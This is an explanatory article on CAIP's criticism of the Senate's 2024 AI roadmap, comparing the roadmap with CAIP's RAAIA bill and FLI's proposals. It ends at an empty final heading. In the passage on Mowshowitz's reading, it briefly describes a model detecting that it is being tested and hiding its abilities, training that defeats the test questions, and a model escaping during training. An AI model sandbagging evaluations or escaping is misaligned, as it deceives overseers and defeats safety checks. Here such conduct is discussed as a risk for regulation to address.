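# The Center for AI Policy's criticism of the Senate's 2024 AI roadmap

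## What the Senate roadmap said about AI risk and AI spending

On 15 May 2024 four US senators, led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, published a 31-page plan for Senate legislation on artificial intelligence. The next day the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, dismissed it as a roadmap with "no destination". CAIP worked on catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm from AI, for example through biological weapons or people losing control of AI systems. In CAIP's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained that a year of listening to experts had produced no draft legislation.

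### Where the roadmap came from

Four senators wrote the plan, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, and called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They were Democrats Schumer of New York and Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The group was informal, not a Senate committee. The Senate committee responsible for a subject, its "committee of jurisdiction", normally drafts the law on it. The four senators wanted to complement that process because AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee".

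The senators behind the roadmap started with three briefings for the Senate in the summer of 2023, the last of them classified. They then held nine closed-door meetings, called the AI Insight Forums, between 13 September and 6 December. The senators moderated, and more than 150 outside experts discussed subjects including jobs, elections, copyright and national security. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates attended the first forum, along with the presidents of the AFL-CIO union federation and the Writers Guild.

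Some people who worry about catastrophic risk attended the forums. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, attended the second. The eighth, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Malo Bourgon. It also included staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and the investors Andrew Ng and Martin Casado. Nobody from CAIP appears on any of the nine participant lists.

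Schumer had decided against writing one big bill. "We're not going to wait to have one huge comprehensive plan", the majority leader said at a conference earlier that month, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). On the day the roadmap was published, he told the Senate that "it's the committees that do the legislating" (*Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*). Committee chairs and their counterparts in the minority party were to use the roadmap as a foundation, and proposals that were ready would not have to wait for the rest. Schumer hoped to see legislation pass by the end of the year. He also said that more than 70 senators had attended at least one forum.

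### The $32 billion

In the roadmap's biggest request, the senators encouraged the executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee to reach at least $32 billion a year in spending on non-defence AI innovation "as soon as possible". They took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal advisory commission. *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), a chapter of NSCAI's final report, recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research and development annually to reach $32 billion by fiscal year 2026. Its baseline was the roughly $1 billion that the government spent in fiscal year 2020.

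The roadmap's appendix gives the last three steps of that path: $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and every year after. According to the senators, everyone at the second forum agreed that the government should invest at least this much. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, later put actual spending in fiscal year 2025 at about $3.3 billion, about a fifth of the commission's figure for that year.

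The commission intended its $32 billion for research and development. The senators' priorities for closing the gap are broader. They include chip design, prize competitions and a large research programme whose subjects include "trustworthy AI" topics such as transparency and security. But they also include election-security grants, new computer systems for the office that enforces export controls, and a backlog of building work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards laboratory.

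The same list includes funding for the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside NIST for testing AI models and developing guidance on their safety. The senators requested this money together with funding for NIST's other AI work. No item on the list has its own dollar figure, so readers cannot tell from the text what share of the $32 billion would have gone to safety.

Part of the money was to come through the ordinary annual budget. The senators wanted emergency appropriations, which Congress can pass outside the annual cycle, to cover the gap between current spending and the target, and Schumer described a "$32 billion surge in emergency funding" in a floor speech. The roadmap also supports additional defence funding "commensurate" with the threats and opportunities, but gives no total. Schumer said that a similar amount could go to defence AI, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road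 map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024).

Publishing the roadmap did not make any of this money available. Congress funds most programmes of this kind in two steps, described in the Congressional Research Service report *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023). An authorization is a law that gives an agency the authority to do something, such as run a programme, but provides no funding by itself. An appropriation is a law that lets the agency spend money from the Treasury on it. The roadmap was a recommendation from four senators, so it did neither. For example, the senators asked Congress to authorise a National AI Research Resource, a shared computing facility for researchers, by passing a particular bill, and then to fund it.

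### The risk provisions, one by one

Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, counted more than 80 recommendations in the roadmap. The chapter "Safeguarding Against AI Risks" fills parts of two pages, and the "National Security" chapter has more proposals about dangerous systems. The table lists the risk provisions from those two chapters and the related funding requests. "Committees" stands for "the relevant committees", the senators' usual phrase, since they seldom specified which ones.

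| Chapter | What the senators proposed | Wording | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks | Detailed testing of AI systems, and no release of systems that "cannot meet industry standards" | "encourages" | Companies |
| AI risks | A risk regime based on what AI systems can do, which protects proprietary information and allows continued innovation | "consider" | Committees |
| AI risks | Standard methods for testing and evaluating risk, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), auditing standards and security standards | "support efforts" | Committees |
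| AI risks | The consequences of releasing models as closed or open source | "investigate" | Committees |
| AI risks | The circumstances that would warrant mandatory pre-deployment evaluation, meaning tests before release | "develop an analytical framework" | Committees |
| AI risks | A centre through which companies and government would share information on AI risks | "explore whether there is a need" | Committees |
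| AI risks | Coverage of short-, medium- and long-term risks in the capabilities-based regime | "consider" | Committees |
| AI risks | Stand-in measures for cases where tests cannot measure capabilities directly | "explore" | Committees |
| AI risks | Research on the risks that AI capabilities pose, and tools for managing them | "develop legislation" | Committees |
| National security | Writing Defense Department policy on fully autonomous lethal weapons into law, or requiring notifications about such weapons | "assess whether" | Committees |
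| National security | Preventing AI models from leaking or reconstructing classified information | "work with commercial AI developers" | Intelligence director's office, Defense and Energy Departments |
| National security | Long-term monitoring of adversaries' AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI) | "consider legislation" | Committees |
| National security | A definition of AGI, an analysis of its likelihood and risks, and a policy based on that analysis | "better define", "characterize", "develop an appropriate policy framework" | Committees, consulting experts |
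| National security | Two national commissions' recommendations on biological and other mass-casualty weapons, including ways to keep adversaries from obtaining what an AI-enhanced bioweapon programme needs | "consider" | Committees |
| National security | Active management of existing export controls on critical technologies | "ensure" | Committees, overseeing the Commerce Department's export-control bureau |
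| National security | New powers to deal with AI's capabilities, including the feasibility of security mechanisms built into high-end AI chips | "investigate whether there is a need" | Committees |
| National security | Export controls on powerful AI systems themselves | "develop a framework for determining when, or if" | Committees |
| National security | Classifying an AI system as secret if it would pose a grave risk in an adversary's hands | "develop a framework for determining when" | Committees |
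| Innovation (funding) | The US AI Safety Institute and NIST's testing infrastructure | "develop emergency appropriations language" | Appropriations Committee, with committees of jurisdiction |
| Innovation (funding) | Assessing and reducing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse | "supports funding" | Defense, Homeland Security, Energy and other agencies |

Some of these need unpacking. By a risk regime the senators meant a system of rules that sorts AI by how dangerous it is, and the experts at the forums had disagreed about how to do the sorting. One option was to go by technical specifications, such as the number of parameters in a model or the amount of computation. Another was to go by use, so that a system for diagnosing patients would face different rules from one that recommends films. The senators leaned towards capabilities, that is, towards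 what a model is able to do whatever its maker intends it for. They accepted that the available tests might not be good enough to measure this, hence the interest in stand-in measures, but they did not name any. (Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is the stand-in that policy people usually reach for.)

The senators said companies should voluntarily test their systems now and hold back those that fall short of industry standards. They did not say who would write the standards, or what should happen to a company that released a substandard system anyway. They left compulsory testing for the committees to consider, though in slightly firmer language than they used for export controls. The committees were to determine "when, or if" export controls should apply, but for pre-deployment evaluation they were to specify "what circumstances would warrant a requirement",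 which seems to assume that some circumstances would.

AGI usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The senators noted that there was no wide agreement on the definition or on how to tell when a system had reached AGI, so they asked for a definition first and a policy afterwards. The classification proposal would borrow from the Energy Department's handling of "Restricted Data", the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design. It is probably the most drastic idea in the document, and it too is a request for a framework.

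No entry in the table includes a numerical threshold, a deadline or a penalty. In the chapter on AI risks, the senators used the words "develop legislation" once, in reference to research.

The roadmap was more definite about privacy, supporting "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and listing the issues it should address. For high-risk uses of AI, in areas such as housing or finance, it asked committees to look for gaps in existing law and to add requirements case by case "if necessary". On liability, it asked them to consider whether developers, deployers and users need additional or clearer standards.

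### What the senators called extreme risk

The roadmap's introduction lists the potential risks that led the senators to form the working group: changes to the workforce, questions about how existing laws apply, shifts in national security and, last, "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios". The senators did not describe such a scenario.

The roadmap's appendix has about half a page on the eighth forum, where participants discussed how to prevent doomsday scenarios. The words "catastrophic" and "existential" (threatening humanity's survival) appear only once each in the roadmap, both in the same sentence of that summary. In that sentence, the senators reported that participants "varied substantially in their level of concern", with some very optimistic and others quite concerned about severe harm. Several participants argued for continuing to focus on existing and short-term harms, partly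 because doing so would build the infrastructure for handling long-term ones. Participants mostly agreed that more research was necessary.

The recommendations themselves use drier language. The senators wrote of "long-term risks", the "magnitude of the risks" from AGI, and a "grave risk to national security". Bioweapons are the only route to mass casualties they spelled out, and they stated plainly that AI could increase the danger.

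### The bills the roadmap endorses

The four senators drafted no new bills but cited six existing ones by number. At least one of the four had sponsored or cosponsored each bill.

They explicitly called for passing S. 2714, the CREATE AI Act, which would authorise the National AI Research Resource. The resource would give researchers free or low-cost access to data sets and computing power, according to the Office of Senator Heinrich's *CREATE AI Act of 2023*. Two other bills served as models for prize competitions. S. 4236 would have the National Science Foundation run contests with prizes of at least $1 million, according to the Office of Senator Rounds' *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2024* (2024). Section 202 of S. 4178 would have the White House science office list priorities for similar contests across the government.

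S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, is the bill that comes closest to addressing AI safety, but the senators did not cite the relevant part, Section 101. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 Section-by-Section Summary* (2024), that section would give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law to research and test AI systems and help develop voluntary standards. It would give NIST's director no new enforcement authority.

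The other three are narrower:

- S. 3050, the AI Advancement Act, has a Section 3 on gaps in financial regulation, which the senators supported. Bodies such as the Federal Reserve would have to report on what they do not know about AI, according to the official summary, GovInfo's *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (2023). The bill would also set up a Defense Department programme that rewards people for finding flaws in AI systems.
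- S. 2138, listed in LegiScan's *Workforce DATA Act* (2023), would have the Labor Department measure what automation does to jobs, and would create a board to advise it on workforce policy.
- The U.S. Senate's *S. 2330* (2023) would let small businesses use government-backed loans to pay for software and cloud computing.

None of the six would require a developer to test an AI model before releasing it, or let an agency stop the release.

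## What CAIP's statement said, and the bill it offered instead

CAIP was a small, new organisation when it criticised the roadmap. It launched in 2023 with money from the Lightspeed Grants programme and private donors. In an early recruiting post, it named three staff: Thomas Larsen as chief executive, Green-Lowe as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. They wanted the US government to have a "stop button for AI", meaning the legal power and the knowledge to shut down the most advanced AI projects in a clear emergency. They thought governments would probably have to hold back unsafe AI development for several years to prevent a catastrophe.

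In the same post, they contrasted CAIP with organisations that were developing ideas and building influence for later. CAIP would write legislative text and lobby for it straight away, and would openly tell policymakers that it was doing so because of the risk of human extinction. So it is not surprising that Green-Lowe looked for draft legislation in the roadmap.

CAIP registered its first lobbyist in December 2023, the month of the last Insight Forum. This timing may explain why none of its staff appear on the participant lists, since the senators invited other people who worried about extinction.

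### Green-Lowe's claims against the roadmap's text

Green-Lowe's main complaint in the Center for AI Policy statement of 16 May was that, after a year of "listening sessions", "Senate leadership has yet to produce any draft legislation". This is correct about the roadmap, since the four senators did not attach a draft bill to it, but it is less fair to the senators individually. Each of the six bills they cited by number had a sponsor or cosponsor among them, and Todd Young had helped to introduce one, the Future of AI Innovation Act, four weeks earlier.

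Still, none of those bills would have imposed a safety duty on the developers of the most capable models. The Future of AI Innovation Act comes closest, and Green-Lowe had already given CAIP's view of it in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024). He welcomed the bill and was "thrilled" by its testbeds for biological, cyber and nuclear threats, but objected that it "relies exclusively on voluntary standards". He argued that some companies would cut corners to get to market first if they were free to ignore best practices. He did not mention the bill in his statement on the roadmap.

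Green-Lowe went too far when he said that the senators had "merely urged Congress to 'analyze' AI risks without advocating for concrete legislation". The verb "analyze" does not occur in the roadmap's recommendations, except in the name of the labour statistics bill. He was probably summarising the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's requests for an "analytical framework" on when to require tests before release and for an analysis of AGI. The senators also asked for a fair amount of legislation. They wanted Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act and a federal privacy law, and they wanted committees to draft laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, AI in critical infrastructure and the data that financial firms use in their models. Green-Lowe was right if he meant legislation on catastrophic risk, because the only law the senators asked for in the chapter on AI risks was one to advance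 research.

He then pointed to CAIP's own bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA). CAIP had posted the text on 11 March, well before the roadmap, and launched it publicly on 9 April. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) explained that the bill matched one part of a 284-page action plan by the firm Gladstone AI. By the launch, on Green-Lowe's count, CAIP had held around 80 meetings about the bill on Capitol Hill. However, no member of Congress had introduced it, so it was still a model bill with no legal standing.

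Green-Lowe also used Schumer's own words against him, quoting the majority leader's statement a year earlier that "our approach to AI must be fast-moving". That was only part of Schumer's position. Roll Call reported that he said in a May 2023 floor speech that "we have got to move fast" but also that "we can't move so fast that we do flawed legislation". Green-Lowe did not dispute that Congress had needed to gather information at the start, but he thought a year was long enough.

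People often credit CAIP with two further criticisms that Green-Lowe did not make in the statement: that the senators put innovation funding ahead of safety, and that they gave too little weight to catastrophic risk. He did not mention money, and the word "catastrophic" appears only where CAIP describes its own work. Neither criticism has turned up in CAIP's newsletter or in press quotations from its staff, though they may have said more on their podcast. The confusion is understandable, since most discussion of the roadmap was about the $32 billion, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy with a focus on safety, and other groups did criticize the spending.

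### What RAAIA would have done

In the May statement, Green-Lowe described RAAIA as creating a government office with the talent and authority "to collect information about AI's dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene as necessary". This is accurate, but it leaves out most of the bill, including the requirement that companies get the government's permission to train their best models. CAIP had been blunter at the launch, when its *Release* (2024) called the legislation "sweeping" and listed permits, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers.

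The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through the bill section by section and quoted many of its clauses. On his reading, it would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, with a head whom the president would nominate and the Senate would confirm. Its senior officials could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years. The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers:

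- Low concern: systems with no capabilities that are likely to pose major security risks. At first, this would cover any system whose final training run used less than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual unit for training compute. Their developers would have no obligations.
- Medium concern: systems at or above 10²⁴ FLOP that do not belong in a higher tier. Developers would register their training plans in advance and test the system every month. If it scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks, they would have to stop training and report to the agency.
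- High concern: systems with at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or systems at or very near the frontier of AI development. These would need permits.
- Extremely high concern: a tier for the agency to define within 12 months. It would have 30 months to set the conditions for releasing such systems, and would consider, for example, whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was safe.

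The compute threshold separates only the bottom two tiers, and the divisions above them depend on a model's capabilities. This approach is close to the capabilities-based regime the senators favoured.

The developer of a high-concern system would need four permits, one each for the hardware, training, possession of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment. Each permit would cover something specific, such as one collection of chips or one group of users, and a substantial change would require a new application. The agency would randomly pick a panel of three "AI Judges", who would be human officials, to score each application within 60 days. The judges could demand outside audits or liability insurance. A company could challenge a refusal before an appeal board and then in the courts. Developers of narrow tools, such as those for fraud detection, could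 use a fast-track form of less than two pages.

Under the bill's liability rules, people who suffered harm could sue a developer without proving negligence. The developer could not argue in its defence that the model was open source or that nobody could have foreseen its misbehaviour. Training a model after the agency had refused a permit would be a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

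In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights or stop frontier AI work altogether. A declared emergency could last up to a year, and only Congress could extend it. The head of the agency could also act first, without the president, for a shorter period.

### One training run under RAAIA and under the roadmap

Suppose a company wants to use 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the compute threshold in RAAIA, to train a model that it expects to outperform every other model on the market. The model would count as high-concern because it would be at the frontier, even if nobody had yet found a dangerous capability in it.

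Under RAAIA, the company would first apply for the hardware permit, explaining how it would protect the chips from thieves and hackers and vet its customers. For the training permit, it would have to state the maximum capabilities it was aiming for and why they would be safe, and commit to a compute budget and a schedule. It would have to predict how the model's abilities would develop during training and have a plan in case the predictions were wrong, which might mean halting the run and telling the government. The judges would also look for protections against the model escaping during training.

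After training the model, the company would need permission to keep the weights, and then permission to release the model. To release it, the company would need evidence that the model was "robustly aligned", meaning roughly that it would reliably behave as its developers intended, and a plan for monitoring the model and shutting it down. The company could spend a lot of money training the model and then fail to get permission to sell it.

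The roadmap would not have required the company to do anything, even test the model, so the company could have trained and released it on its own judgement. If the committees had finished the framework the senators asked for, a law requiring tests before release might have followed. Somebody would still have had to decide which models the law covered, what the tests were and which agency would enforce it.

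RAAIA left the scoring criteria and the whole definition of the top tier to the new agency, so neither CAIP nor the senators answered the hardest question of what makes a model too dangerous to release. But CAIP wanted an agency to answer it by a deadline, with the power to refuse permits in the meantime, whereas the senators left it to committees with no deadline, and companies would carry on as before until then.

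### Objections to the bill

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called RAAIA "shocking in its authoritarianism" in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Companies would need permits to develop software, even for weather forecasting, and the agency could attach whatever conditions it liked. Its administrator could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months on his own authority. Anyone who bought, sold or gave away a single listed chip without the right form would commit a crime. Open-source projects would have to identify every user and check that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". The agency would also keep the fines and fees it imposed, which Chilson thought would encourage it to impose more.

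Green-Lowe replied with a letter to the editor that called the article "deeply misleading" and said the bill explicitly exempted harmless systems such as weather models. Mowshowitz thought the truth was somewhere in between, because weather forecasting is on the fast-track list and a developer might still have to fill in a short form. Green-Lowe also said the administrator's emergency powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. If so, Chilson was wrong about the six months, although two months is still a long time for one official to have the power to close an industry.

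The reply on open source was weaker. Green-Lowe said open-source projects would pay no application fees and regulators would have to treat them fairly, which does not answer the point about tracking users. Mowshowitz, who supports strict rules for advanced AI, thought a high-concern model with openly available weights could not meet most of the deployment criteria anyway. Its makers could not monitor the copies or shut them down, and anyone could retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

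Green-Lowe did not answer the complaint about chips in the letter, or Chilson's charge that CAIP had tried to shield the agency from Congress and the courts. Chilson overstated this charge when he wrote that the bill would exempt the administrator from the Congressional Review Act, a law that lets Congress overturn agency rules. Under the clauses Mowshowitz quoted, the administrator could skip the usual waiting period for an urgent rule, but Congress could still overturn it.

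Another clause, which is harder to defend, would make it easier for the agency to reissue rules that Congress had overturned. Normally, an agency cannot replace an overturned rule with one that is "substantially the same". Under RAAIA, a new rule would count as different if it changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%. So if Congress overturned a rule that applied from 10²⁴ FLOP, the agency could reissue it with a stricter threshold of 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Mowshowitz wanted this provision removed.

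Otherwise he thought that RAAIA was "a serious, thoughtful model bill", and most of his objections were practical. He considered 10²⁴ FLOP too low a threshold. The judges would consider an applicant's reputation, which might favour insiders or let an administration punish a company it disliked, and he would have preferred more fixed requirements that companies could read in advance. He also noticed that the bill gave companies an odd incentive not to ask for a permit, because using or improving a frontier model without ever asking would be a misdemeanour, while asking and then ignoring a refusal would be a felony. An acquaintance of his who had experience of political work called the bill "a very good v1" but would have given the job to an existing agency.

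The Center for AI Policy invited congressional offices to use "part or all" of its *Model Legislation* (2024) and offered to help them adapt it. The bill had no congressional sponsor when Chilson wrote his article.

### How the senators defended their method

Schumer replied that the critics had misjudged the roadmap's purpose. According to *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024), he said the senators never intended it to produce legislation, only to inform the committees that would write it. The group's work was to "supplement, not supplant" that of the committees (quoted in Roll Call).

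Schumer explained this approach in his speech to the Senate. Congress had a long record of legislating on health and defence but almost no experience with AI, so he thought it should proceed with humility. Laws would also need support from both parties, and he considered compromise better than "getting nothing done". There was already some progress, as the Senate Rules Committee was working on three bills about AI in elections that same day. He later met with the committee chairs and, according to *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*, urged them to send bills to the full Senate on subjects including bias, deepfakes and access to AI.

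The timing also made a big bill harder to pass. In GZERO Media's *Chuck Schumer's light touch plan for AI*, Danny Hague of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought that a comprehensive law was unlikely in 2024 and that the senators probably knew it. He thought existing agencies and committees could act sooner. Rumman Chowdhury, who had attended the first forum, told Roll Call that the group was unlikely to have got specific legislation through in an election year when voters cared mostly about the economy. Jon Lieber of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, was less sympathetic. He did not see why the working group had been necessary and thought a Senate committee should have handled the matter.

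These are good reasons not to have expected a law on the scale of RAAIA in 2024, and CAIP's failure to find a sponsor supports them. But they do not explain why the senators could not publish a draft. In April, Young had co-sponsored a bill on voluntary standards with the chair of the Commerce Committee, on which he sat. He and his colleagues could likewise have introduced a short bill on testing before release and let the committee amend it.

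## How other AI safety groups responded

Most of the other groups worried about catastrophic risk responded more favorably to the roadmap than CAIP did. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group on emerging technologies, applauded the senators on the day they published it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also applauded them on 16 May, the same day CAIP issued its statement. All three groups wanted Congress to legislate, and FLI later proposed rules nearly as strict as CAIP's.

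### FLI's praise and its June paper

Tegmark (2024), the president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), wrote in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* that the senators had taken an "important step toward tangible legislation". He was glad that they recognised the risks from AGI but wanted "more action as soon as possible", though he did not name a bill he wanted passed. He thought the United States was far behind Europe on regulation, and pointed out that OpenAI and Google had both released new models that week without meaningful oversight.

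The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) a month later, on 17 June. FLI credited the senators with "a remarkable grasp of the critical questions", but made much the same complaint as Green-Lowe, more politely. The senators had mostly asked committees to consider frameworks that might later lead to laws, when they could have offered frameworks themselves. FLI accepted that deferring to committees was normal, but feared that the process would take until it was "too late for effective policy intervention", especially with a November election that could change Congress's priorities and members.

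FLI also thought committees were poorly suited to handle the most advanced systems. Financial regulators can oversee an AI tool built for finance, but a general-purpose system might be used in schools, hospitals, banks and the army without being specialised for any of them. The senators had given a similar reason for forming their working group.

### How FLI's rules would work

FLI wanted Congress to license the most advanced general-purpose systems. Before releasing one, the developer would have to show that it was safe, secure and of net benefit to the public. Independent auditors employed or accredited by the government would check this and could block the release if they found a significant unresolved risk. Developers of weaker systems could do some of the assessments themselves. The licence would cover distribution, whereas CAIP's bill, RAAIA, also required permits for the hardware and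 the training run.

Regulators would need a way to decide which systems to examine before anyone had tested them. FLI suggested requiring an audit and a licence for any system that met at least one of several thresholds, such as 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens (roughly, word fragments) of training data, or a certain benchmark score. FLI considered compute the best predictor of a model's abilities so far. But a compute threshold alone would miss capable models as training became more efficient, and companies could design their models to stay under it.

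The figure of 10²⁵ FLOP matched the EU's AI Act and was a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. FLI said that fewer than ten existing systems exceeded it. The data threshold would probably cover many more. A fairly small model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would use five times the threshold amount of data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this model would need about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below even the 10²⁴ FLOP at which RAAIA's obligations began. FLI offered the numbers only as examples and may not have intended this result.

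Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Frazier that she welcomed the senators' focus on the specific capabilities that create biological risks, and preferred it to regulating by proxies such as compute.

FLI's liability rules had two levels. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or the equivalent in capability, developers would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Between roughly 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, courts would presume that the developer had been negligent unless the developer proved otherwise. Anyone harmed could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible, such as the developer or the business that deployed the system, and those companies would divide the cost among themselves.

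The argument for strict liability relies on the existing legal category of "abnormally dangerous activity". An activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. FLI compared advanced AI to a nuclear power plant, where an accident is unlikely but could be extremely severe. It argued that leading experts had already warned of catastrophe, that developers could not remove the risk by being careful, and that only a handful of companies could train such models. FLI also said the risks "cannot be anticipated", which is in some tension with calling them foreseeable. It presumably meant that people can foresee serious harm without knowing what form it will take.

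The Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed a central federal authority that would regulate general-purpose systems and advise other agencies on AI in their own fields. FLI suggested starting it inside the Commerce or Energy Department to avoid the delay of building it from scratch. The cybersecurity agency CISA had begun in a similar way inside the Department of Homeland Security.

Elsewhere in the paper, FLI proposed requirements where the senators had asked questions. It wanted Congress to create the centre for sharing information on AI risks, make developers of advanced systems give it documentation, and require chips with built-in security mechanisms for training those systems.

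### ARI's applause

ARI had a more immediate reason to be pleased, because it had helped lead a joint letter, with more than 90 signatories, asking Congress to fully fund NIST's budget request for AI work. *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Release of Senate AI Roadmap* (Gastfriend, 2024) lists this funding among the measures in the roadmap that ARI had been advocating, although the senators had not given an amount.

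Gastfriend, ARI's executive director, was impressed that the senators had covered current harms, innovation, national security and emerging threats in one document. He did not complain about the lack of a draft bill. He said that Congress now needed to pass legislation building on the roadmap and that "the cost of inaction is too high", but did not specify what the legislation should require of developers.

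### Mowshowitz's close reading

Mowshowitz, who had reviewed RAAIA mostly favourably, also went through the roadmap line by line in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, again writing as thezvi. He found most of the policies he cared about in the text: testing before release, proxies such as compute, export controls on AI systems, security mechanisms on chips and an investigation of AGI. He had not previously considered one of them, classifying very powerful systems as secret. He was also relieved that the senators favoured rules based on what a model can do, because he thought rules based on its declared use were doomed.

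The senators never mentioned extinction or loss of human control, and he found it "scary that such concepts are that-which-shall-not-be-named". He guessed that at least one person involved cared about these risks and got the proposals included, but that others were sceptical enough to have the reasons left out. Still, he thought the proposals made sense even for people who worried only about ordinary national security. He would have preferred a bolder document but found it "hard not to consider this a win".

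He recognized that the wording was weak, describing the whole document as "encouraging another group to consider maybe someone doing something". On AI risk, he thought the senators asked good questions but put off answering them. He worried most that the important proposals would get lost among the others, or that committees would address everyday harms in ways that caused real problems.

He also saw a "big conceptual danger" in the emphasis on tests. If committees based their rules on test results, a dangerous model might pass, and he listed more than a dozen ways this could happen. Testers might miss an ability that users later bring out with better prompts, extra software or a little more training. A developer might train a model to fail the test's specific questions while leaving the broader ability intact. The model might detect that it was being tested and hide what it could do. Testers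 might also ask the wrong questions, or fail to understand what a very capable system had done.

Mowshowitz thought that more tests and more varied testers would help, and that the problem was easier when a new model resembled one that people already understood. But if a model was large enough to go beyond earlier ones, he would not trust a reassuring test result by itself. He wanted to combine tests with other approaches and "an extreme degree of caution".

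He also noticed that the senators assumed a model was dangerous only once a company released it. A sufficiently capable model might do harm during training or testing. CAIP's training permits were meant to address that risk, which FLI's distribution licence would not cover.

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy researcher, had a similar concern, according to Mowshowitz. His main conclusion was that a capabilities-based approach puts a huge burden on evaluations. He also drew attention to the funding for NIST and for the Commerce Department's export-control bureau.

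### Who complained about the $32 billion

The charge that the senators had put spending ahead of safeguards came mainly from civil-rights and accountability groups. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected many of their statements. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who ran the AI Now Institute, called the forums "a stalling tactic" and warned that the $32 billion could give more power to the companies that already controlled AI infrastructure. In *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy* (Hendrix, 2024), West said public money for AI would very likely end up with a few large firms because they dominated the market.

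The Electronic Privacy Information Center made the point most directly in *Senate AI Roadmap Fails to Recognize or Address AI Harms* (2024), which contrasted the $32 billion with the roadmap's "few meaningful proposals to address AI safety and harmful impacts". Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology did not cite the figure but also said that investment was not enough without guardrails. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told Roll Call that the senators had focused "almost solely" on investment that would bolster Big Tech.

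These groups wanted some of the same remedies as the AI safety groups. Kak and West wanted companies to demonstrate that their products were safe before releasing them, which is close to FLI's burden of proof. But they were mostly concerned with existing harms, such as discrimination in housing and hiring. About a dozen organisations published a "shadow report" on 20 May, according to the Economic Security Project's *New Shadow Report Addresses Gaps in the Senate Roadmap for AI* (2024). Paromita Shah of Just Futures Law, who co-wrote it, told Hendrix that the debate needed to move away from existential threats, a view CAIP is unlikely to have welcomed.

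Mowshowitz was not worried about the total and expected sensible AI spending to pay for itself through economic growth. But he objected that the senators had taken a number from a commission and attached a wish list to it without making a budget. He suspected that semiconductor projects could take up most of the money.

### Critics who wanted less safety regulation

Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, thought the senators had focused too much on catastrophic risk. He liked the proposals on talent and on measuring AI's economic effects, but complained to Miller and Hendrix about provisions for "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". He singled out the new export controls and the proposal to classify AI systems in the way nuclear secrets are classified.

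Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market group, was more relieved than alarmed by the roadmap. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, he pointed out that the senators had largely avoided proposing a new AI agency, compulsory licensing and audits. In Mowshowitz's summary, Thierer was also happy that the senators did not mention existential risk, but he disliked their suggestion that committees review which uses of AI to limit or ban.

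The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that May 2024 would be remembered as "the month that the AI safety movement died" in a column published in The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024). He cited the roadmap's support for research spending and for keeping ahead of China, along with record stock markets and the lack of papers in leading science journals predicting the end of the world. Cowen wanted companies to release AI systems and make them safer along the way.

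Cowen was right that the senators cared a great deal about innovation and China. But he did not discuss the proposals that worried Mittelsteadt, which are hard to reconcile with his claim that the AI safety movement was dead.

### Why the verdicts differed

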